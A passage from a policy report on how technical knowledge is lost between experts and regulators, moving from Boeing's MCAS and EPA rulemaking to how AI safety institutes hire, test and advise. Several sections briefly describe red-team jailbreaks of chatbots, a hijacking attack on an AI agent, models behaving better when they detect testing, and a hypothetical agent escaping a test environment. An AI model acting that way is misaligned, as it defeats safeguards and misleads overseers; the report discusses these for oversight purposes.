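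The law also required modern cockpit alerts on new airliners approved after the end of 2022. Boeing still needed approval for two more versions of the MAX. Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements, including better angle-of-attack data. Boeing had again argued successfully for keeping its 737 cockpits similar, but this time Congress made the decision in public and attached conditions.

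The FAA had become more cautious even before the law took effect. It decided for itself whether the redesigned MCAS complied with its regulations, rather than delegating those decisions, according to HSToday's summary of a later inspector general review. It was still turning some of these practices into written procedures. But doing more of the work itself did not guarantee the FAA's independence. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

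Pressure on delegates has been harder to remove. Boeing still pays them, although the FAA can approve each one. The 2020 law created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against members, but that they could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

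In 2021 the inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. It set target dates almost five years away for many, partly because it wanted to coordinate with foreign regulators. As of June 2026, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two as open. One is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which had allowed the MAX's sensors to go without reassessment. The other is for the group that evaluates pilots' training and manuals to document its approvals and the results of its test flights.

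## Where between the expert and the final rule is knowledge lost?

One of Boeing's delegates asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, but the question never reached the FAA. Technical judgements also get lost in more ordinary ways before an agency publishes a rule. Advisers with a stake in the outcome withhold information, summaries leave out important conditions, and lawyers and political officials rewrite what is left. Researchers have good figures on who talks to US agencies, but nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge is lost at each step.

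### What an interested adviser will reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker but wants something slightly different. Suppose the FDA wants to limit how far the readings from a surgical robot's two sets of sensors may differ before the robot halts. The right limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 millimetre. The manufacturer's engineer knows exactly what it is, but the FDA official does not and cannot check what the engineer says.

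The official wants the right limit, and the engineer wants one 0.05 millimetres higher, to avoid needless halts. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the limit that is set and the one they want, so a gap of 0.2 millimetres is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1.

If the official simply believed the engineer, the engineer would add 0.05 to the true figure. An official who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the engineer would add 0.10, and so on. No exact figure is credible. But the engineer doesn't want a limit that is far too high either, which makes vague messages credible. At best there are three:

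| Engineer's message | Where the right limit lies | Limit the official sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The official picks the middle of each range because that gives the smallest expected loss. If the right limit is 0.133, the engineer wants 0.183, which is equally far (before rounding) from the 0.067 the official picks after hearing "low" and the 0.300 after hearing "medium". If the right limit is lower, truthfully reporting "low" gets the engineer closer to the limit they want, so they do.

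This also explains why there are only three messages. If the ranges below and above a boundary have widths w₁ and w₂, the point halfway between the official's two choices is (w₂ − w₁)/4 above the boundary. The engineer is indifferent there only if that distance equals the bias, b, so

w₂ − w₁ = 4b.

With a bias of 0.05, each range must be 0.2 millimetres wider than the one below it. Three ranges fit, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which add up to 1. Four would need at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 millimetres, but only 1 is available. At a bias of 0.25, the second range would have to be 1 millimetre wider than the first, so even two ranges don't fit. The official then learns nothing and sets the limit at 0.5 whatever the engineer says.

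With the smaller bias, the official's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.13 millimetres, compared with 0.29 without advice. It would be 0.05 if the official let the engineer set the limit. The model therefore gives some support to delegation like the FAA's, as long as the delegate's bias is small. It assumes, though, that the official knows how large the bias is, which a real regulator can only guess.

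### Evidence and rival advisers

An adviser who has to produce evidence is in a different position. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts Crawford and Sobel's "cheap talk" with models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the engineer has test results that prove the right limit. If it is 0.9, the engineer will show them to avoid getting a lower one. The official can then infer from silence that the right limit is below 0.9, which gives an engineer whose robot needs 0.8 a reason to show the results too. The same reasoning applies to each lower limit, until silence suggests the lowest one and almost everybody discloses.

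Officials can draw conclusions from a company's silence about evidence only if they know the evidence exists. The FAA could infer nothing from Boeing's silence about its test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS, because it didn't know the test had taken place.

The official could also consult a rival, such as an engineer who works for a patients' group and wants a stricter limit. In theory, a decision-maker with several advisers and more than one thing to decide can learn everything the advisers know. Vespa and Wilson tested this in a laboratory in *Communication with Multiple Senders*. Decision-makers learned everything in some settings, but usually they learned only part of it. Advisers exaggerated, and decision-makers used different rules of thumb to interpret what they said. Consulting a rival also requires that there be one with the relevant knowledge.

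### What summaries leave out

An agency's experts may want to pass on everything they know and still fail, even when nobody hides anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one cause "structural secrecy" in her study of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster. The Field Guide, a website on safety research, describes it as an effect of the organisation's structure, in which work is divided among groups and information stays in silos, both between groups and up the hierarchy.

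On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters more than the designers expected. Each time the shuttle survived, NASA accepted the damage as understood and tolerable in its formal pre-flight review. A manager who saw only the outcome of a review would learn that the risk had been judged acceptable, but not that the standard for "acceptable" had loosened.

The conflict over the final decision to launch Challenger was more open. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

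Something similar happened before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that engineers had seen foam hit the shuttle during launch and asked for satellite images of the damage, but NASA managers refused. The official investigation largely adopted her explanation, but this isn't independent confirmation, because she wrote most of the relevant chapter of the investigation's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

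NASA was running its own programme rather than regulating somebody else's, but regulators also work from summaries. For the surgical robot, a judgement might change like this on its way up:

1. A reviewer writes that a limit of 0.5 millimetres is safe if the motors are new and the software checks the sensors 100 times a second.
2. The branch chief tells the division director that tests support 0.5 millimetres.
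3. The director tells the commissioner that 0.5 millimetres is safe.

Each summary is reasonable for a busy reader, but the commissioner cannot know that the limit may be unsafe for a five-year-old robot.

### Too much information

An official can also miss what matters because there is too much to read. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses the term "information capture" for control over a rule gained through excessive information and the effort of dealing with it. US law requires agencies to consider everything that participants submit but does almost nothing to make participants keep it short or clear, which Wagner calls "filter failure".

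A well-funded firm can keep sending letters, memos, comments and petitions until overstretched staff give in. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out, so the agency loses people who might have told it which material was wrong or irrelevant.

Unlike other kinds of capture, information capture can work on officials who resist the industry, and it doesn't require bad intentions. If thirty firms each send an honest 100-page comment, agency staff have to read 3,000 pages.

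The theory is hard to apply because it is hard to tell excess detail from necessary detail. A chemical plant is complicated, and a firm that explains its own plant at length may be helping the agency.

### Who talks to the agency first

The best figures on these contacts come from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollutants issued between 1994 and 2009. The EPA had to base these rules on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved, so it needed to know what equipment firms used and how well it worked. One official told the researcher Cary Coglianese that the EPA asked firms for help early to avoid writing ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

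Before the EPA published a proposal, it had an average of 170 recorded contacts with industry for each rule. About half of these were part of formal requests for information. It had nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. After publication:

- industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent;
- public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules, while industry commented on all of them;
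- the EPA made changes in response to about 13 of the 22 significant issues that commenters raised on the average rule;
- 83 percent of the significant changes weakened the rule.

Public interest groups' requests also succeeded less often. The EPA rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one.

A rule can be weakened without becoming less informed, since a firm may point out that a requirement is impossible to meet. Wagner, Barnes and Peters also couldn't tell large changes from small ones, and the students who classified the changes often disagreed. Rules that drew more industry comments were weakened in more places, which is consistent with information capture, but a proposal with many mistakes would also attract many comments and need many corrections. None of these problems explains the imbalance before publication,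 when the EPA was making its first choices and public interest groups were almost absent.

Environmental groups were more active in court. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, probably because these groups had sued over delays. The lawsuits got rules written, but the rush may also have made the agency more dependent on industry for facts.

Comments on the EPA's chemical testing rules were similarly imbalanced. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) found that industry sent more than 89 percent of the comments and public interest groups less than 5 percent.

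### Writing for the judge

Staff also have to turn uncertain findings into text that can survive a lawsuit. Wagner (2025) argues in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* that US judges ask whether an agency got the disputed facts right, when they should ask whether it used a trustworthy process to reach them. In 1983, for example, an appeals court overturned a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation partly because the Consumer Product Safety Commission had relied on a single study of 240 rats.

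A scientist would normally want to explain the limits of such a study, but doing so in a rule gives opponents material for a lawsuit. Outside review is risky because reviewers' criticisms can also help opponents. Wagner concludes that staff do best to defend the points industry is likely to attack and disclose little else. Scientists often draft alongside lawyers and economists from the start, so readers can't tell which conclusions are the scientists' own.

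Most rules never reach a judge. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that courts reviewed only 8 percent of the same 90 air-toxics rules. But the threat of a lawsuit can shape a rule's text even if nobody sues.

The Tobin Project, a US research organisation, is more optimistic. It argues that people have often greatly exaggerated capture because they overlook defences such as court review and public comment. These defences do seem to work for the EPA's national air quality standards, where environmental groups and industry both participate vigorously and researchers credit court review with improving the science. For the air-toxics rules, however, court review was rare and the comments were lopsided.

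### Political editing

Political appointees can alter a finished analysis, withhold it, or ask at the outset for one that supports a decision they have already made. The managers who held up the CFTC's finished research papers had a similar power. In one case Wagner describes, an official told government scientists "to find an analysis that works" for removing a species from the endangered list. Notes of the instruction became public, and a court reversed the decision.

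Such notes rarely become public. Agencies can withhold documents that are part of their internal deliberations, and courts have generally let them withhold draft scientific analyses on those grounds. Officials don't have to record conversations.

It is therefore hard to say how often appointees interfere. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, collected 60 examples of political interference with government science, and 93 percent of them served industry's interests. Most of the examples came from whistleblowers, so the list is a poor guide to the total and may overrepresent the kinds of interference that whistleblowers object to. Wagner acknowledges that appointees have limited time and that many scientists resist them.

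Career managers, like appointees, sometimes alter findings. Whistleblowers at the EPA reported that managers had changed staff assessments of chemical risks without telling the scientists who wrote them.

### When the people who know leave

If the reviewer who knew that the robot's 0.5-millimetre limit assumed new motors leaves the FDA, a successor may find only the limit and not the assumption. Good records would prevent this loss, but an agency that keeps its doubts out of the published rule to avoid lawsuits may not have written them down anywhere else.

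Long rulemakings increase the risk of losing knowledge. The FAA's rule on pilot error came out 14 years after a working group started on it. Large staff cuts can also remove, all at once, everyone who remembers the reasons behind a rule. Wagner notes that in July 2025 the EPA announced it would close its scientific research office and begin firing hundreds of chemists, biologists, toxicologists and other scientists.

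### Why experts shouldn't always get their way

Some of this filtering is legitimate. Scientists who assess a chemical have to decide which studies to trust and how to apply results from mice to people, and their values can affect both choices. Laws also require them to answer questions that science can't settle, such as whether a risk is "unreasonable". Wagner accepts that scientists may have values in common that the public doesn't hold.

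Suppose the FDA's engineers estimate that a looser limit on the robot would cause one more injury in every 100,000 operations but prevent 500 interruptions. They have no special authority to say whether that is worth it. Voters can remove a president who gets such choices wrong, but not a reviewer. A president can also make agencies work together, and can intervene when staff grow too close to industry. Civil servants who don't share the president's party also seem to finish rules more slowly, which gives a president practical reasons to supervise them.

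Some secrecy may also be justified, because officials may be less frank about their doubts if every draft becomes public, and an unfinished analysis can mislead people.

These are good reasons to let political leaders choose a different limit from the one their engineers prefer, but much weaker reasons to let those leaders change the engineers' estimate of injuries. Choosing the limit and estimating the injuries are hard to separate when the evidence is uncertain, because someone has to decide how cautious the estimate should be. But the EPA comes fairly close to separating science from policy when it sets national air quality standards. It consults the public on the questions, its scientists assess the evidence, and a political appointee then decides what to do. If the head of the FDA publishes the engineers' estimate and explains why fewer interruptions are worth an extra injury, the engineers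 may hate the decision, but it still takes account of what they know.

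## How do AI safety institutes get expertise, and who uses it?

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee what the government's AI experts thought about the risks of advanced AI and asked them to publish their assessment that afternoon. The experts work at the UK AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff but no power to regulate, so they could have done little if Burnham had ignored their letter.

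Their American counterpart has a much smaller budget and no permanent director. The Trump administration has reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models. The European Union's AI Office is both a centre of expertise and a regulator that can fine the companies whose models it examines.

| Body | Resources | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it make a company change a model? |
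|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | No | No |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | No | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not technical | Yes | Yes |

### How Britain hires AI researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founders wanted technical expertise inside government and had to compete with some of the best-paying companies in the world to get it. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty".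 Technical staff get a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary, according to the institute's careers page. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, though some posts need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain.

Slow hiring was another problem. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, but the Commission, which regulates recruitment, can legally make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, and its department argued that the team had to grow quickly and that the rest of government lacked people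 with the necessary skills.

The Commission agreed to try "class approvals". The institute could appoint a small number of people without open competition, as long as it met conditions on the type of job and the method of selection. There were several safeguards:

- Candidates had to pass multiple technical and behavioural interviews.
- The institute reported regularly to the Commission, which monitored whether it met the conditions.
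- The Commission publishes all the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, which are senior grades.

The Commission was satisfied enough to increase the department's allowance of exceptions and offer the same arrangement to other organisations. This is the Commission's account of its own scheme, and it gives no figures on how well the recruits performed or how long they stayed. But the design seems sensible, because open competition is meant to prevent officials from hiring their friends, and a demanding technical interview also helps prevent that.

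The safeguards do less about conflicts of interest, since a highly capable candidate may still hope to return to an AI company. The Commission also describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so the institute, like the CFTC with its visiting economists, has to find a way to retain specialists' knowledge after they leave.

The AI Security Institute's leadership has already changed a good deal. In mid-2026 its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In October, the institute's *Current openings* invited interest in the job of research director. By November, Irving was a former chief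 scientist, Leung had become vice-chair, and the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### What the testers can and can't see

The institute tests many leading models before release. The New York Times watched four of its experts try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

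The institute knows much less about how companies make these models. Its researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created, according to the newspaper. The institute's website, however, mentions "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their general approach to safety but keep training details secret.

Those details can affect how a tester interprets a result. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of questions about dangerous chemicals, and the model then refuses every such question in a government test. A tester who knew about the training would try unfamiliar questions, or ask in another language, before concluding that the model was safe. Without that knowledge, the tester might overestimate the model's safety. A model may also behave better because it detects a test, a problem the institute studies.

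The UK AI Security Institute's access to models depends on goodwill. It cannot legally compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Five months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The explanation quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "Because they're American companies".

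The institute regained access after 17 days, when the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House may not have been the only cause of the trouble, since *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute learns mainly by testing models before release, so a 17-day delay can take up the whole period in which its advice would have been most useful.

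### From a hacking test to the prime minister

One of the institute's findings can be traced most of the way to the top of government. The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete by themselves. In one test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

The institute found at first that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference adds up quickly. With a doubling time of *d* months, the length of task grows in a year by a factor of

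2^(12/d).

If the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every eight months, a model that can manage a one-hour task would have a successor a year later that could manage a task of about 2.8 hours, or about 5.3 hours if the doubling takes five months.

These results were part of the research behind the letter to Burnham. The letter also discussed AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. It concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

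The measurements don't prove that conclusion. A model can get much better at hacking without being able to design its own successor, so the institute also had to rely on its knowledge of companies' research and its own judgement. The directors acknowledged this in the passage Burnham read to the committee, writing that they "remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

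That caveat reached the prime minister, whereas Boeing's assumptions about MCAS did not fully reach the regulator. But it was missing from the main quotation in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Burnham said that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also called for international agreement on four principles:

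- people can control AI and tell when it is going wrong;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

The institute's staff will help make these more specific, since the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. It will also offer companies independent evaluations. None of this yet obliges a company to do anything.

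It's also hard to know how much the letter changed. It is dated November 29, but Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before, and the Budget had already set aside another £500 million for purposes that include testing advanced AI and defending against cyberattacks. A major cyberattack on the work and pensions department that month had given him another reason to act. The letter probably gave technical support to a policy already taking shape, which is still a real use of expertise. The institute had also been advising the government long before it wrote the letter. Until the end of September, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

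The institute's vice-chair now advises the government's AI Taskforce on security. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) places the taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, so she still has a short route to the prime minister.

### When a company makes the repair

Most of the institute's findings go to AI companies. When its red team, the staff who simulate attacks, breaks through a model's safeguards, it gives the results to the model's developer. The team's leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. In 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out.

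This is quick and requires no new law. But the company decides whether a repair is good enough, and the public usually can't check, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. A company that disagreed with the institute about a serious flaw could release the model anyway.

The AI Security Institute does publish some of its work. Its findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. In another study, featured on its website in October 2026, the institute found that recent models whose weights anyone can download were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister could use the newer figure directly. If a company restricts a closed model because it is too good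 at hacking, the government may have less than half a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

### Three names and two lost directors

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. On September 29, 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with the president's preferred "super intelligence", and the centre took its current name soon afterwards.

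The US center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Developers submit their models voluntarily.

The centre has also lost two directors in one year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted less than a week in April, while the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, cites Washington Post sources who said that officials pushed him out because he had worked for the company. His successor, Chris Fall, came from a long career in government research and three years at the non-profit MITRE. He resigned in July after about three months.

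According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), an official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, and the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November, Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still doing the CAISI director's job as well as his own.

The centre's staff can do useful work even with little money. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published by OpenAI in September 2025, describes an example. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI itself, and took control in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The team needed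 expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and the confidence to keep going after OpenAI's engineers had judged the flaws harmless.

Since then, it has become harder for outsiders to learn what the centre finds. In June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to people cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Security concerns can justify withholding a detailed account of how a model attacks computer networks, but they are a weaker reason to withhold a summary of how well it did.

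### Closer to the White House

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the plan to The Information, whose White House source gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

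Critics fear political officials will alter or suppress findings, perhaps to please the AI industry. Others think the centre will have more influence, and might get more money, if it is closer to the president.

The second argument is stronger than it may sound, because independence is of little use to an agency if nobody asks for its advice, and the centre seems to have been peripheral to several important decisions. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most powerful models, and lifted the ban later that month when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. In July the White House launched a programme to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws. As Сизов recounts, CAISI was not central to the first episode and was not on the list of federal bodies in the second.

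But the critics also have evidence. Being in the Commerce Department did not protect the centre's right to publish. If The Information is right that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, two months before news of it came out, the department is not solely to blame for the halt. The administration has also been secretive about the wider testing programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give a non-profit group key documents, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

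Britain's institute is also close to its head of government, which appears to have helped it. But Burnham asked his experts to publish their letter, so anyone can compare their words with his. If CAISSI's staff give the White House a frank assessment and an official softens it, nobody outside will be able to tell. There is no public evidence that this has happened. By early November, there was also no sign of the extra money that some of the arrangement's defenders hope for.

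### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had legal duties since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

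The office's powers would have been useful to the British testers in September. It can:

1. require a company to hand over technical documents, including a description of how it trained the model;
2. evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, and demand access that can extend to source code;
3. require the company to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

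The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the office less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it still needs staff who can understand the information it receives. The FAA, for example, had the legal power to ask Boeing about MCAS but did not know which questions to ask.

Recruitment is in some ways harder for the AI Office than for the British institute. The office hires most of its technical specialists as contract staff on EU pay scales, and they normally have to be citizens of a member state. An American who has trained models at OpenAI could apply for a technical job in London but usually not for one in Brussels. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and many of the staff worked on subjects other than the safety of the most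 advanced models.

The AI Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and can be reappointed. The panel resembles an American advisory committee, but it can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if its members believe that a model presents a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. A part-time expert may notice a danger that the office's staff have missed, but members must be independent of AI providers, which excludes people currently working at the companies that know most about these models.

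The office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so outside expertise has had a more visible effect on its guidance than on its enforcement. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how to meet the AI Act's requirements, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also advises the British institute, chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must show another way that it complies with the law. That gives the experts' advice more force than a letter to a prime minister, even though the advice did not come from a test.

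### New York and Illinois will need experts too

American states are creating more demand for the same small group of people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law places a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers.

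Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent escaped a test environment and got into another company's computers. The New York office would have to decide whether the developer had described the incident accurately and followed its own framework, and whether the same thing could happen again soon. A bank examiner knows how to read a company's records sceptically, but the office also needs someone who can understand how the agent escaped. Few people with that expertise will accept a state salary when they could earn several times as much working for the developer.

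Illinois will rely more on outsiders. Its law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). State officials will need less skill in testing models but more in judging auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for their accounts, officials will face a version of the FAA's problem with Boeing's delegates. Qualified auditors may also be scarce, because the AI companies, the federal centre and the British institute all recruit people with similar skills.

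Neither state can count on the federal centre's reports to fill the gap while it isn't publishing them.

### Moves to and from AI companies

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people move between these bodies and AI companies, so the evidence consists of individual careers. Leung and Irving brought experience from OpenAI to the British institute, and Burns went from Anthropic to the American one. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. When Leung gave up her full-time jobs, she took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution rather than returning to a company. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances.

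Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was on course to be worth $900 billion. The sale removed an obvious conflict of interest, but few public servants would be willing to give up such a large potential gain.

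Burns's removal shows a different risk of hiring from industry. If the reported reason is correct, he lost the post because the government was fighting with his former employer, not because anybody had found that he favoured the company. A few companies employ most of the people who have built the most advanced models, so an agency that rejects candidates from whichever company is out of favour will have trouble finding a director who has done that work.

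Someone who tests models for a government and hopes to work for an AI company later has mixed incentives. Finding a serious flaw in a model shows skill, much as winning large damages did for the SEC's lawyers, and Davies's team deals directly with the engineers who might one day hire its members. But a harsh public report would embarrass those same engineers. The institute itself also has a reason to be tactful, because a company that feels badly treated can decline to send its next model.

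## Which remedies have worked, and would they suit an AI safety institute?

Agencies have tried most of the obvious remedies for lost expertise, but few have measured the results. The best evidence concerns conflicts of interest. SEC accountants miss more errors in accounts that their old firms audited, and officials across the US government adjust their careers to avoid restrictions on later jobs. The evidence on pay, dissent and legal powers comes mostly from individual agencies, and hardly anyone has tried a guaranteed right to publish.

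For an AI safety institute, the main recommendations rest on evidence of very different strength:

| Recommendation | Loss it targets | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recruits from judging their former employer's models for at least three years | Errors that look normal to a former insider | Measured effects of the conflict, though not of the remedy |
| Restrict testers' next jobs by the work they did, not by their pay | Leniency towards future employers | Measured effects, mostly small |
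| Hire faster, and pay more where possible | Specialists who never apply or soon leave | Case evidence |
| Give staff a formal way to dissent, with a deadline in days | Warnings that managers overrule | Case evidence |
| Make companies list the safety tests they have run | Facts that stay inside the company | Case evidence |
| Pair each short-term specialist with a permanent colleague | Knowledge that leaves with its owner | Case evidence |
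| Publish a summary of each test by a fixed date | Findings that officials soften or withhold | Argument alone |
| Limit the share of testers from any one company | Blind spots that colleagues share | Argument alone |

### Higher pay and faster hiring

In 2018 the FDA reported that it paid at least 20 percent less than the private-sector average in ten critical occupations, according to GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022). Supervisors were especially hard to find because the agency couldn't pay specialists enough to make management attractive. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 let the FDA appoint scientists directly and pay them more.

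It's hard to say what the law achieved. The FDA first used its new power in February 2018, so the power cannot explain an earlier drop in vacancies at the agency's drug center. Those fell from more than 900 in May 2016 to 650 in July 2017, according to RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists. GAO found that the agency used the higher pay to recruit and keep scientists and doctors, but had no measures of whether its staffing strategies worked. Its last agency-wide workforce plan ended in 2012, and the officials in charge a decade later didn't know about it. Congress had also let the health department hire up to 2,000 scientists on better terms, but the department had not used that power by May 2020, according to GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2020).

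The SEC has its own pay scale and pays more than the ordinary civil service. Between 2012 and 2024 the agency rose from 19th to fourth in a ranking of midsize federal workplaces. GAO connects the rise with better personnel management, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of pay separately. Higher pay did not prevent the departures of 2025, when 599 of the 871 people who left took voluntary offers to leave, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026). Such offers appeal most to people who can easily find other work, and those are often the specialists an agency raises pay to keep.

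An AI safety institute has a much larger pay gap than the FDA did. Doubling the British institute's top salary of £145,000 would still leave it far below the multimillion-dollar packages that some of its staff gave up. Slow hiring is easier to fix. The FDA's target under the Cures Act of hiring people in less than 80 days is much longer than AI specialists expect to wait, but other institutes could copy the British institute's exceptions to open competition without more money.

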